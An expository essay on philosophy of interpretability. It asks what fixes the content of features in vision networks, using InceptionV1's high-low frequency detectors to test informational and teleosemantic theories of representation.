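# What Determines the Content of Internal Features in Vision Networks

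## The question, and an example feature from an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category for it, such as "hummingbird" or "microphone". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using millions of numerical settings that an automatic training procedure has adjusted on example images. Along the way, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found that some of these numbers are higher when the photograph contains a recognisable thing, such as a curve, a dog head or a wheel, and they name each number after that thing.

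Such a name is a claim about what the number stands for. The claim is harder to justify than it looks, because a number halfway through a network depends directly only on the numbers just before it. If such a number goes up whenever the photograph shows a dog, it could stand for the dog, a furry arrangement of pixels, a certain pattern of activity one layer earlier, or the category "dog" that the network is about to output. Philosophers have asked the same question about states of animal brains since at least the 1980s, and interpretability researchers now face it each time they label a feature.

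### From pixels to a category

A digital image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each of which is three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue at one point. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of units (or "neurons"). A unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

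*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the outputs of earlier units, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the constant and *a* is the unit's activation. A unit "fires" when *a* is high. An active earlier unit pushes *a* up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier Google researchers built in 2014, as sums of this kind.

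InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit applies the same small grid of weights (five by five, say) at every position in the layer below. The pixels that can affect a unit at one position make up its receptive field. In the first layer, the receptive field is a patch a few pixels wide. It widens with each layer, because a unit that combines twenty-five neighbouring positions depends on all the pixels in their receptive fields.

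The weights start out random. During training, the network receives photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures that people have sorted into a thousand categories, and outputs a probability for every category. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, compares the output with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many adjustments, the classifier works. No one specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

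*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), from the same group as *Zoom In*, catalogues 1,056 units in the network's first five layers. First-layer units respond mostly to edges at a particular angle and to contrasts of colour. The second layer adds edge units that tolerate small shifts in position, and the third adds units for lines, tiny curves, and fine and coarse texture. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has units for larger curves and small circles, and the fifth, mixed3b, has units that respond at the borders of objects. Much deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues report a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose.

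The same question applies to newer designs such as the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of fixed size, turns each patch into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers that mix them. Researchers often study directions in these networks, which are weighted combinations of many units, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 directions from DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer that learned from images without labels. They found that classifying an image, dividing it into regions and estimating depth use different sets of these directions, often with little overlap.

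### The causal chain

Take a photograph of a hummingbird in front of distant leaves. Light reflects off the bird and the leaves, passes through a lens and strikes a sensor, which records pixel values. The pixel values fix the activations in layer 1, layer 1 fixes layer 2, and so on up to the category. Write *A*ₖ for all the activations in layer *k*, and *A*₀ for the image. Then

*A*ₖ = *g*ₖ(*A*ₖ₋₁)

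where *g*ₖ is the arithmetic of layer *k*. The scene appears nowhere in this formula. If a real bird and a good print of a bird happen to yield the same pixels, they yield the same activations in every layer. Likewise, two different images that happen to produce the same activity in layer 3 produce the same activity from layer 4 onwards. "Mediation" is a convenient name for this fact: the scene affects a feature only through the image and whatever layers come before.

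A feature results from a chain of causes, and it could in principle be about any of them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the difficulty with the example of a brain state that dogs cause. The light reflected from the dog and its projection on the retina also cause the brain state, and it is unclear why one of these causes rather than another should fix what the state is about. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

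In a trained network, the category is the final output, which the network computes after its features. But the category also helped to form those features, because people labeled each training photograph with the correct category, and those labels helped to set every weight.

### Vehicle and content

Some of the confusion about features is verbal. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for two different things. In *Zoom In*, features are mostly parts of the network, arranged in layers and connected by weights, but the essay also mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features", meaning features of the dog. Elhage and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on how networks pack many features into few units, usually use the word for something in the input, like the colour red or a dog snout,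 but occasionally for a direction in the network's activation space.

Philosophers distinguish between a vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. For instance, the activation of a unit may be a vehicle whose content is a dog's head. Using "feature" only for vehicles, meaning units or directions inside the network, avoids confusing the two. "Which layer has the curve detectors?" is then a question about vehicles, and "Does this unit represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things?" is a question about content. A complete answer about vehicles can leave questions about content unanswered. Olah and colleagues remarked that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector.

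What makes a state a representation at all is a separate question from what gives it the content it has, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions that address the first question. Harding writes about language models but intends the argument to apply to a wide class of neural networks. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property on some input.

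Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. The misrepresentation condition is the contested one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close relatives of the other two but leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. Whether or not a representation must be able to misrepresent, error is very useful for working out its content. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses "information" to mean whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event, and information in this sense is always true. A unit that fires at a dog carries information about the dog, the light and the pixels all at once, but to say that it fired *wrongly*, one has to commit to a particular content.

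### High-low frequency detectors

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) studied fifteen units in mixed3a of a kind they had not expected to find. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image, so a fine texture has high frequency and a smooth or blurred region has low frequency. Each of the fifteen units fires when one side of its receptive field contains high-frequency detail and the other side does not. This pattern is common in photographs because a lens focuses at one distance. When a bird is in focus and the leaves behind it are blurred, for example, the boundary between sharp and blurred regions is usually the bird's outline.

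The first evidence comes from feature visualization, in which an optimiser starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise one unit's activation as far as it can. Whatever appears in the resulting image is there because it made the unit fire more. Every image that Schubert and colleagues obtained this way had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. The contrast persisted when they optimised a batch of images to be as varied as possible, which would probably have exposed any other strong triggers.

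Schubert and colleagues then collected the ImageNet crops on which a unit fired most. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others had no such background, such as crops showing the text of a watermark or the place where the brushed metal of an MP3 player met its shiny screen. They conclude from such cases that high-low frequency detectors are not the same as boundary detectors.

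Photographs vary in too many ways at once to isolate the cause of a unit's response, so the researchers also drew artificial images with one frequency on each side, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The weights explain how the detectors work. For all of them, the strongest connections from the layer before come from the same two groups of units, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. Write *W*(*c*, *p*) for the weight that a given detector places on earlier unit *c* at position *p*. Schubert and colleagues approximated these weights as

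*W*(*c*, *p*) ≈ *h*(*c*)·*s*(*p*) + *l*(*c*)·*t*(*p*)

Here *h* and *l* are never negative and give each earlier unit's share in the fine and coarse groups, respectively. The spatial layouts *s* and *t* can take either sign. These two layouts were nearly opposite. On one side, fine-texture units excite the detector and coarse-texture units inhibit it, and on the other side the effects are reversed. On artificial textures, both groups responded to frequency and were mostly insensitive to orientation. A detector's preferred angle therefore comes from the layout of its weights, since its inputs have hardly any orientation preference.

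The detectors feed many kinds of units in the next layer, mixed3b. Of the twenty mixed3b units most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries by combining frequency contrast with other cues such as edges and colour. Downstream units often respond in the same way whichever side is sharp. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other networks (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50), always between 29% and 33% of the way through, so the example is not unique to one classifier.

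A rough parallel exists in mice. For *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. They used it to generate, for each neuron, twenty images that differed as much as possible while still driving the neuron strongly, then checked the predictions by showing such images to the same animals. Many neurons responded to any crop of a preferred texture in one part of the receptive field and to only one fixed pattern in the other, with higher frequencies on the texture side. Ding and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be specialised detectors of object boundaries defined by abrupt changes in texture and frequency. Schubert and colleagues saw a broadly similar response profile but declined to call it boundary detection. We can't tell which description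 is right just by measuring when a cell or unit fires.

### Four candidates for the content

Two test images can separate frequency contrast from object boundaries. One is a flat printed sheet with a fine pattern on its left half and plain paper on its right, which has a frequency contrast in the middle but no object boundary. The other shows two objects side by side, both in sharp focus and with the same texture, so there is a boundary between them but little or no frequency contrast. A high-low frequency detector with the right orientation should fire in the middle of the sheet and respond very little between the objects. All four candidates for the detector's content are compatible with these responses, but whether the responses are correct depends on which candidate is right.

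| Candidate | What the detector's firing represents | Firing on the printed sheet | Silence between the two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier-layer activity | Fine-texture units are active on one side, coarse-texture units on the other | Correct | Correct |
| Image pattern | The pixels have high frequency beside low frequency | Correct | Correct |
| Distal property | One object ends here and something else begins | Error | A missed boundary |
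| Evidence for an output class | The photograph is more likely to belong to certain categories | Depends on the sheet's true category | Depends on the objects' true category |

Unlike either image, a detail in the weights distinguishes earlier-layer activity from the image pattern as candidates for what a detector represents. Schubert and colleagues noticed that bright greens and magentas also seem to activate the fine-texture group slightly. If a patch of plain magenta slightly raised a detector's activation by this route, that activation would be accurate as a representation of the previous layer's activity but not of the image. If detectors do represent earlier-layer activity, they can hardly ever be wrong, because their activation is a fixed function of that activity.

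The evidence candidate is the vaguest of the four at this depth. A frequency contrast might be evidence for categories that people tend to photograph against a blurred background, perhaps small birds, but any such content would be spread thinly over many categories. This candidate seems more natural for units close to the output.

The answer matters to anyone who relies on a unit's label. Suppose an engineer reads "boundary" beside one of these units and then applies the network to scanned documents, or to phone pictures in which everything is sharp. She would expect the unit to be active at the edges of objects and inactive inside a page. If the label were "frequency contrast", she would expect activity wherever dense print meets a blank margin, and very little where two sharp objects touch. The watermark and the MP3 player suggest that the second set of expectations would be more accurate.

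The label also affects where she looks for a fault. Suppose a boundary unit in mixed3b fires at a watermark and the network outputs the wrong category. If the frequency detector represents boundaries, it was wrong, and the remedy is to change what makes it fire. If it represents a frequency contrast, it was right, and the fault is in the later unit, which needed only that contrast to fire. Harding includes misrepresentation among her conditions because it helps explain why networks fail, and here the two labels explain the same failure differently.

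Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask whether the content of an internal vector depends on its relation to inputs from the environment, to outputs, to training examples or to other vehicles. The main positions divide along similar lines. On the indication view, a feature represents the condition its activation correlates with. On teleosemantic views, it represents what training shaped it to detect. On consumer-based views, it represents whatever later layers use it to respond to. On computational-role views, its content comes from its place in the whole pattern of connections among features. Sceptics about determinate content hold that nothing in the network or its history singles out one of the four candidates, and that the choice of label reflects the labeller's purposes.

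## The view that a feature represents what its activation indicates

The indication view holds that a feature represents whatever its activation reliably indicates. Researchers can check a claim about what a feature represents by counting how often its activation and the thing it supposedly represents occur together. Philosophers call such theories informational theories of content, and they are appealing because they explain content using only probabilities.

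### From certainty to the strongest dependence

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known early version of this view in 1981. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián state his condition that a state R carries the information that S if, under certain background conditions, the probability of S given R, P(S | R), is 1, while the background conditions alone leave P(S) below 1. A detector would therefore carry the information that a boundary is present only if it never fired without one. The detectors that fired at watermark text do not meet this condition.

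The condition has two well-known faults. Hardly any state in nature makes another state certain, and if R can represent S only when S obtains, R can never misrepresent. To allow for error, Dretske separated a learning period, which fixes the content and during which error is impossible, from a later period in which errors can occur. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that the same difficulties arise within the learning period. In a vision network, for example, the learning period is training, and the watermarks come from the training collection. If every trigger during training helps to fix the content, the content already covers watermarks.

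Later theorists gave up certainty and compared degrees of dependence instead. In Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not be the class that did cause it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián turn the idea into two conditions that R must meet to represent S:

- P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other condition S′
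- P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representation R′

Suppose wolves and fat cats sometimes trigger a group of neurons, DOG, but dogs trigger it most reliably. Dogs may also be the most reliable trigger of another group, MAMMAL. But a dog is more likely to be present when DOG is active than when MAMMAL is active, so on this view only DOG represents dogs.

The philosopher Rosa Cao, commenting on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*, objects that Usher meant these as separate schemes for two kinds of content, and that he applied them only to a list of candidates fixed in advance. The list matters a great deal. In Chris Eliasmith's less restricted version, from 2000, the content is the set of causally related events with the highest statistical dependence on the neural state under all stimulus conditions.

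These theories suit interpretability, because a researcher can run a network on a million images and record every activation. The standard methods already estimate both probabilities. Researchers collect the image crops on which a unit fires most, which bears on P(S | R), and show the unit artificial images, which bears on P(R | S). Neuroscientists have long done something similar, taking a cell in early vision to represent the stimulus most likely to drive it strongly. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, gives this closeness to scientific practice as a reason to explain content by statistics rather than biological function. The newer theories also allow some error, because P(S | R) can be less than 1.

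### Mutual information along the causal chain

"Strongest dependence" needs a measure, and the usual one is mutual information. For two variables U and V,

I(U;V) = Σ p(u,v) log₂ [ p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is in bits. It equals H(U) − H(U | V), where H(U) is the uncertainty (entropy) of U and H(U | V) is the uncertainty that remains once V is known. It is zero when the variables are independent and can never exceed H(U).

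Let O be some property of the scene, such as whether a boundary is present at a given place, X the image, and H₁ and H₂ the activations of two successive layers. Because of mediation, they form a chain, O → X → H₁ → H₂. The data processing inequality, a standard result that Gatterbauer and Aslam, in *Foundations and Applications of Information Theory*, give for chains of three variables, then yields

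I(H₂;H₁) ≥ I(H₂;X) ≥ I(H₂;O)

The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that H₂ carries about H₁ and X together:

I(H₂;H₁) + I(H₂;X | H₁) = I(H₂;X) + I(H₂;H₁ | X)

The second term on the left is zero, because the image gives no further information about H₂ once H₁ is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So H₂ carries at least as much information about H₁ as about X. The same reasoning shows that H₂ carries at least as much information about X as about O.

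In a trained classifier each layer is fixed arithmetic, so H₁ leaves no uncertainty about H₂. That makes I(H₂;H₁) equal to H(H₂), the most that H₂ can share with anything, and no remoter cause can beat the previous layer. It can tie, however. The image fixes H₁ and so fixes H₂ too, which means that the image and the previous layer get the same score. Any noise between layers, such as brains have, would break the tie in favour of the nearer cause. The boundary gets a lower score than either, because knowing whether a boundary is present does not settle what the activations will be. (A complete description of the scene and the camera would settle them, or nearly, but nobody proposes that as a label.)

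Suppose, for example, that a boundary is present at half of all positions. A frequency cue appears with probability 0.9 where there is a boundary and 0.1 where there is none, and the feature is active exactly when the cue appears.

- The cue is present half the time, so the uncertainty about the feature is 1 bit. Knowing the cue removes all of it, so the feature carries 1 bit about the cue.
- Knowing whether there is a boundary leaves the feature active with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits about the boundary.

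No feature that depends only on this cue can carry more information about the boundary than about the cue. *HGR maximal correlation and the ratio of mutual informations* (2011) discusses a formula for the highest possible ratio of boundary information to cue information. For a symmetric yes-or-no case like this one, that limit is the square of the correlation between cue and boundary, 0.8² = 0.64, so the feature carries at most 64% as much information about the boundary as about the cue.

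### The charge of wrong distality

Artiga and Sebastián use the same tendency as an objection to informational theories of the mind. Their example is a network of neurons in the fusiform face area, a region of the brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. On an informational theory, a state represents the condition on which it has the strongest statistical dependence.
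2. States normally depend more strongly on their nearer causes than on their remoter ones.
3. So the theory gives the face neurons a content that is too near, such as activity in the thalamus (an earlier stage of the visual pathway) or "face-looking thing".
4. The neurons represent faces.
5. So the theory is false.

If a feature represents whatever its activation depends on most strongly, it may represent something closer to the activation than the object we take it to detect. Artiga and Sebastián point out that we identify faces by detecting things that look like faces, and we detect those by detecting certain visual features, and so on back to the last state that triggers the neurons. The neurons' activity normally depends more strongly on that last state than on faces. In a feedforward network, the data processing inequality guarantees that a feature's activation depends at least as much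 on the layer just before it as on anything earlier in the chain, at least if dependence means mutual information between whole variables.

Another commentator, Dan Ryder, supplied a necessary refinement. Sebastián and Artiga had imagined a brain state for red moving objects that gets its input from separate states for red and for motion. They had claimed that this combined state depends on the motion state at least as strongly as on red moving objects. Ryder replied that this is false if enough moving things are not red, because the motion state then often occurs without the combined one. But the red and motion states together predict the combined state better than the object does. Sebastián and Artiga accepted the correction, which also applies to high-low frequency detectors. A single fine-texture unit predicts a detector's firing poorly, because the unit also fires in the middle of a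 lawn, where the detector does not. The whole arrangement of fine-texture and coarse-texture activity predicts the detector's firing perfectly.

Step 4 remains, and here a vision network differs from a brain. The reason for saying that the neurons represent faces is what people recognise and do. Nobody has a comparable reason for saying that a unit in mixed3a represents boundaries, and its discoverers named it after an image pattern. A defender of the indication view can therefore accept a near content for early units. A near content is harder to accept for the unit that fires at dog heads in any pose. The same reasoning implies that this unit represents a pattern of activity one layer down, and that nearly every object label in interpretability is wrong.

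### Restricting the candidates

Eliasmith noted that any vehicle probably has its highest dependency with another vehicle. He therefore added the condition that the content must not fall under the computational description of the system. This rules out earlier neural states as the content.

Sebastián and Artiga find this clause ad hoc. They also argue that it is circular, since computations operate on representations, and we need a theory of content to know which states are representations. Their third objection is that it rules out by definition one brain state representing another, which several theories of consciousness require. The circularity is less worrying for an artificial network, because its arithmetic can be written down without assigning content. A more serious problem is that the clause excludes too little. Frequency contrast in the image is external to the network's layers,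 and the feature's activation still carries more information about it (1 bit) than about the boundary (0.53 bits).

Other restrictions have the same weakness or look arbitrary. The philosopher Robert Rupert allows only natural kinds as contents, and Usher allows objects but not objects in a particular situation, such as a dog glimpsed in the dark. Some rule of this kind seems unavoidable because, as Ryder explains, a visual state for squares carries more reliable information about squares in good light than about squares in general. But if we exclude "square in good light" because we find it an odd category, we assume what a theory of content should explain.

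### Dretske's appeal to constancy

A more promising reply does without a list. Cao points to perceptual invariance, the fact that a high-level visual state can stay the same while lighting, distance and viewing angle change the image. Many different intermediate states lead to the same final state, so each of them may be a worse guide to it than the object is. Dretske had gestured at this kind of convergence in his 1981 book. (Peter Schulte later built a theory of distal content on constancy mechanisms, though *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* calls a core part of it a restrictive version of a solution that Dretske published in 1986.)

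To test this, suppose the frequency cue in the example above comes in four equally common forms, say feathers, fur, wire mesh and small print, each beside something smooth. The feature fires at all four, and each form is present at one position in eight. As Cao's reply predicts, the feature now carries more information about the boundary (still 0.53 bits) than about whether any one form, such as feathers, is present (0.14 bits).

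Sebastián and Artiga answer that the right competitor is the disjunction, "feathers or fur or mesh or print beside something smooth", and that the feature carries the full 1 bit of information about it. The same holds for the disjunction of all the intermediate states that lead to the final one. I think the arithmetic is correct, but the answer is more convincing in some cases than in others. Here the disjunction can be described naturally as high frequency beside low frequency. For a unit that responds to a dog head in any pose, the disjunction of all the image patterns that trigger it may have no description shorter than a list, and "dog head" looks like the better label. But brevity is not a statistical property of the unit, so preferring the shorter description adds something to the indication view.

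A defender might also replace mutual information with a measure of *usable* information, which takes into account how hard the information is to extract. Nottingham, in an informal post on the data processing inequality, recounts the example of encrypted text. Unlimited computation could recover the plain text, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from the encrypted version. Usable information can therefore rise from layer to layer, and a simple decoder may find boundaries more easily in a later layer than in the pixels. This measure helps to compare layers as sources of information about boundaries, but not to choose between two contents for one feature, at least in the single-cue example, where the cue is the easiest thing to read from the feature.

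### Heemskerk's maxMI

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, agrees that the candidates need restricting and looks for a principled way to do it. On the proposal, called maxMI, the content of a representation R is whichever item shares the most mutual information with R, out of a set of items that all share some. Heemskerk adds three constraints: R may take only values that later systems can use, the external item may take only values that the senses can discriminate, and the set must come from the "C-function" of the subsystem R belongs to. The idea of a C-function comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, and means roughly what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole, regardless of how it came to do so.

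Heemskerk illustrates the proposal with an imaginary neuron that helps people recognise faces. The neuron might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. To decide, one estimates how often each value of these measurements occurs and how often the neuron fires at that value, then calculates the mutual information between each measurement and the neuron's firing. On this proposal, the neuron represents the measurement with the highest mutual information. But all three are facial measurements equally distant from the neuron in the causal chain, so the example doesn't test whether the proposal can distinguish distal causes from proximal ones.

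The content that maxMI assigns to a high-low frequency detector depends on the set of candidates. If the set contains both frequency contrast and boundaries, maxMI gives frequency contrast. If frequency contrast is left out because the classifier's capacity is to recognise objects, maxMI gives boundaries, but the function has then already settled how distal the content is. Artiga and Sebastián suspect that once a notion of function is precise enough to solve the distality problem, information may have no role left in fixing content. That seems too strong here, since mutual information could still decide between a boundary and, say, a change of surface colour. Candidates can also tie. Heemskerk treats items with equal mutual information as a case of "natural indeterminacy", and in a deterministic network the image and every earlier layer tie.

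A feature's content could also include more than one condition. In Brian Skyrms's theory, a signal's content is a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state of the world, on a logarithmic scale. When the single-cue feature fires, the entries are +1 for "cue present," +0.85 for "boundary present," and −2.32 for "no boundary." Cao considers it a strength that the list can include both near and remote conditions. However, someone who has to give a unit one label must still choose among them.

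### The disjunction problem

Suppose horses trigger a state, and so do cows in poor light. The cow causes an error if the state represents horses, but not if it represents "horse or dimly lit cow". The disjunction problem is to explain why the state represents horses rather than the disjunction.

Statistical dependence alone favours "horse or dimly lit cow" over "horse" as the content of the state, because each time a dimly lit cow triggers the state, the match with "horse" gets worse and the match with the disjunction gets better. This widening has no natural stopping point. If a unit fires at boundaries, watermarks and the front of an MP3 player, "boundary or watermark" fits its firing better than "boundary", and adding the MP3 player improves the fit again. The best fit is "one of the images at which this unit fires", under which no firing counts as an error. A researcher who widened a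 label after every false alarm would end up with the same result.

Comparing only P(R | S) avoids this. The probability of R given a disjunction is a weighted average of its probabilities given each part, so if horses trigger the state more reliably than dim cows do, "horse" scores higher than "horse or dim cow". But in the earlier example, the same comparison ranks the cue above the boundary, 1 to 0.9. Ranking by P(S | R) is worse, because "S or S′" is always at least as probable given R as S is. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined 8 basic theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. Roche and Sober consider three responses to this result and find some promise in one.

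Usher's approach allows occasional mistakes, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that it cannot allow enough of them. They use the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's alarm state occurs for 60% of the bees and 60% of the droneflies it meets, and that 40% of the insects the predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies. Then droneflies cause 60% of the alarms, and neither insect triggers the alarm more reliably. Yet the state must mean something like "bee", because otherwise we could not explain why the predator passes up harmless food. Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on these theories, killing some bees could change what a predator's state is about.

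The same worry applies when the dataset changes. If the unchanged single-cue feature is applied to images in which boundaries occur at 5% of positions, it fires at 14% of positions, and only about a third of those have a boundary. A label based on what is usually present when the feature fires would then have to change, even though the network's weights are the same.

Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers an information-theoretic account meant to solve both misrepresentation and the disjunction problem. But if surprise is measured in the usual way, as the negative logarithm of probability, the account does not solve the problem of distality. When the single-cue feature fires, it reduces the surprise of the cue by 1 bit and that of the boundary by 0.85 bits, so the account again selects the nearer condition as the feature's content.

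Heemskerk explains error by appeal to functions, which a part can fail to perform. That makes sense for a damaged brain. But when a unit in a classifier fires at a flat printed sheet, its weights and inputs make it fire, and nothing in it has broken. Calling this a malfunction requires a standard that the unit's arithmetic doesn't provide.

### Content as what a decoder can recover

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) keeps the emphasis on information but drops the link to causes. It defines content as what a readout procedure recovers from the activations. If *h* is a vector of activations and π is the procedure, *h* represents *s* exactly when π(*h*) = *s*. Many vectors can represent the same thing, including vectors that no image would produce. A separate mapping gives the true answer for each input, and a vector misrepresents the input when its readout differs from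 that answer. When someone looks at a rope and reports a snake, the neural activity represents a snake, but the true answer is "rope". To exclude trivial readouts, the procedure must also give the right answer for at least two inputs whose true answers differ.

They tested how far activations can be pushed from their normal values before the image can no longer be recovered. They recorded the activations for 64 ImageNet photographs in layers of several vision networks, including VGG19 (a convolutional classifier), DINOv2 and CLIP (which learned from images paired with text). They then added random noise at ten strengths and used feature inversion to search for an image whose activations matched the noisy ones as closely as possible. An untrained generator network produced the candidate images, because its structure discourages fine-grained artefacts.

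Onoo and colleagues measured both the noise and the damage by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two sets of numbers. They counted recovery as successful if the reconstruction was within 0.1 of the original image. The "representation size" of an image in a layer is the largest disturbance of the activations that still allows successful recovery.

| Where the noise was added | Representation size (mean ± standard deviation) |
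|---|---|
| Pixels, with no network | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| VGG19, first block | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| VGG19, second block | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| VGG19, third block | 0.73 ± 0.09 |
| VGG19, fourth block | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| VGG19, fifth block | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

In the third block, activations that correlate with the originals at only about 0.3 still yield nearly the same photograph. The generator's tendency to clean up noise can't account for this, as the figure for pixels shows. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and lower layers of CLIP gave similar curves, although many of the CLIP reconstructions were a single flat colour. In VGG19, eight correctly classified photographs had larger sizes than eight misclassified ones, especially in later layers, and images of pure noise had a size of zero.

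Onoo and colleagues attribute much of the effect to redundancy, because layers with more units tended to have larger representation sizes, though the trend weakened in the higher layers. The results are good evidence that the content of a whole layer need not be tied to the exact activations that an image causes. They bear less directly on single features, because a photograph can't be recovered from one unit. They also can't be evidence that the content is the scene rather than the image, because feature inversion searches only among images.

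Onoo and colleagues' definition is more flexible than their experiment. It allows the recovered signal to be the input, a compressed description of it or any hidden variable of interest, which brings back the distality problem. An engineer could train one decoder to report boundaries from a high-low frequency detector and another to report frequency contrasts. Both would often be right on ordinary photographs, so both would pass the test for non-triviality. On the flat printed sheet, only the frequency decoder would be right. Both decoders read the same activation, so the difference comes only from what the engineer trained each one to report.

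## The view that a feature represents what training shaped it to detect

In teleosemantic theories, a state's history determines what counts as an error, because neither a unit's arithmetic nor a decoder supplies that standard. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helps to explain why animals have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not their function, because the noise does not help to explain why animals have hearts. If a state has the function of responding to something, it can fail to perform that function, and the failure is a misrepresentation.

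In a vision network, the relevant history is training. If training shaped a unit to respond to object boundaries, then on a teleosemantic view the unit represents boundaries, and its response to a watermark is an error, however often it occurs. A unit's present responses would not be enough to justify a label, because two units with the same responses could have different histories. Philosophers devised teleosemantic theories for animals, but *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk abstract from Umeå University, reports that they have had some success with artificial networks too.

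### Neander's theory and the toad's prey detector

The philosopher Karen Neander developed a version called informational teleosemantics, which focuses on how a state arises rather than what happens afterwards. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* presents Peter Schulte's formulation of its core claim. A perceptual state R has the content "something D is present" if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to things that are D, because they are D. The system has this function if earlier systems of the same type responded in this way and this helps explain why selection favoured the type.

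Neander's main example is the toad. When a worm moves past, T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain become active, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. To find out which property of the worm matters, Neander asks what would have happened if the object had had only some of the worm's properties. A small, elongated strip of cardboard moving lengthwise activates the cells, although it is neither a worm nor food. Food without that shape and motion does not activate them. Neander concludes that the cells represent something small and elongated moving lengthwise. Others think that they represent worms, or something edible.

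Philosophers call that disagreement over which property of the worm the cells represent the vertical problem. The distality problem is whether the cells represent the worm or just the worm-shaped image on the toad's retina. Both problems arise for a unit that fires at a hummingbird's outline. If the unit represents something in the scene, it might represent an object's boundary or only a visible change between two regions. A high-low frequency detector fires at the flat printed sheet, which is the counterpart of the cardboard, so Neander's test favours the visible change over the boundary. It is still an open question whether the detector represents anything beyond the pixels.

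Neander's test can't settle that question, because it compares properties of one event, and the worm and its retinal image are separate events in a causal chain. She also accepts that if a system was selected for doing one thing by means of another, it was selected for doing both. The toad's visual system responds to worms by responding to patterns of light, so it has both functions, and its cells seem to represent both worms and patterns of light.

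Neander's solution is that when one candidate carries information about another but not vice versa, the second is the content. The retinal image carries information about the worm but not the other way around, so on her view the content is the worm rather than the image. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so she must have a different relation in mind, more like the one between a footprint and a foot.

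Schulte objected that the rule can assign content that is too remote. Suppose an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The insect's redness carries information about potassium, so under the rule the toad's state represents potassium-rich food. Yet Neander insists that perceptual states represent surface properties, not hidden ones. In a photograph of a bird, the rule could likewise select whatever explains the outline, such as the bird's species, instead of the outline itself.

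### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps Neander's framework and adds three conditions:

- A constancy mechanism must produce the state.
- The content is the most natural of the state's normal causes, where "natural" means roughly "least disjunctive".
- If several normal causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them, meaning the one nearest to the state.

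A normal cause is a cause of the kind that operated when selection favoured the system. Schulte again uses the toad to illustrate constancy. An elongated object one centimetre high activates the T5(2) cells both when it is far away, with a retinal image 2° high, and when it is close, with an image 32° high. A small elongated object was present every time the cells helped toads to catch prey, but no single type of retinal image was. Schulte infers that the system's function is to respond to the object, not to any particular type of image.

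The naturalness condition excludes the disjunction of all those images, "an image of this kind or that kind or ...", which would otherwise remain a candidate for the content. In the case of the red insects, the immediacy condition selects "red speck" over "potassium-rich snack", because the two are equally natural but the red speck is nearer.

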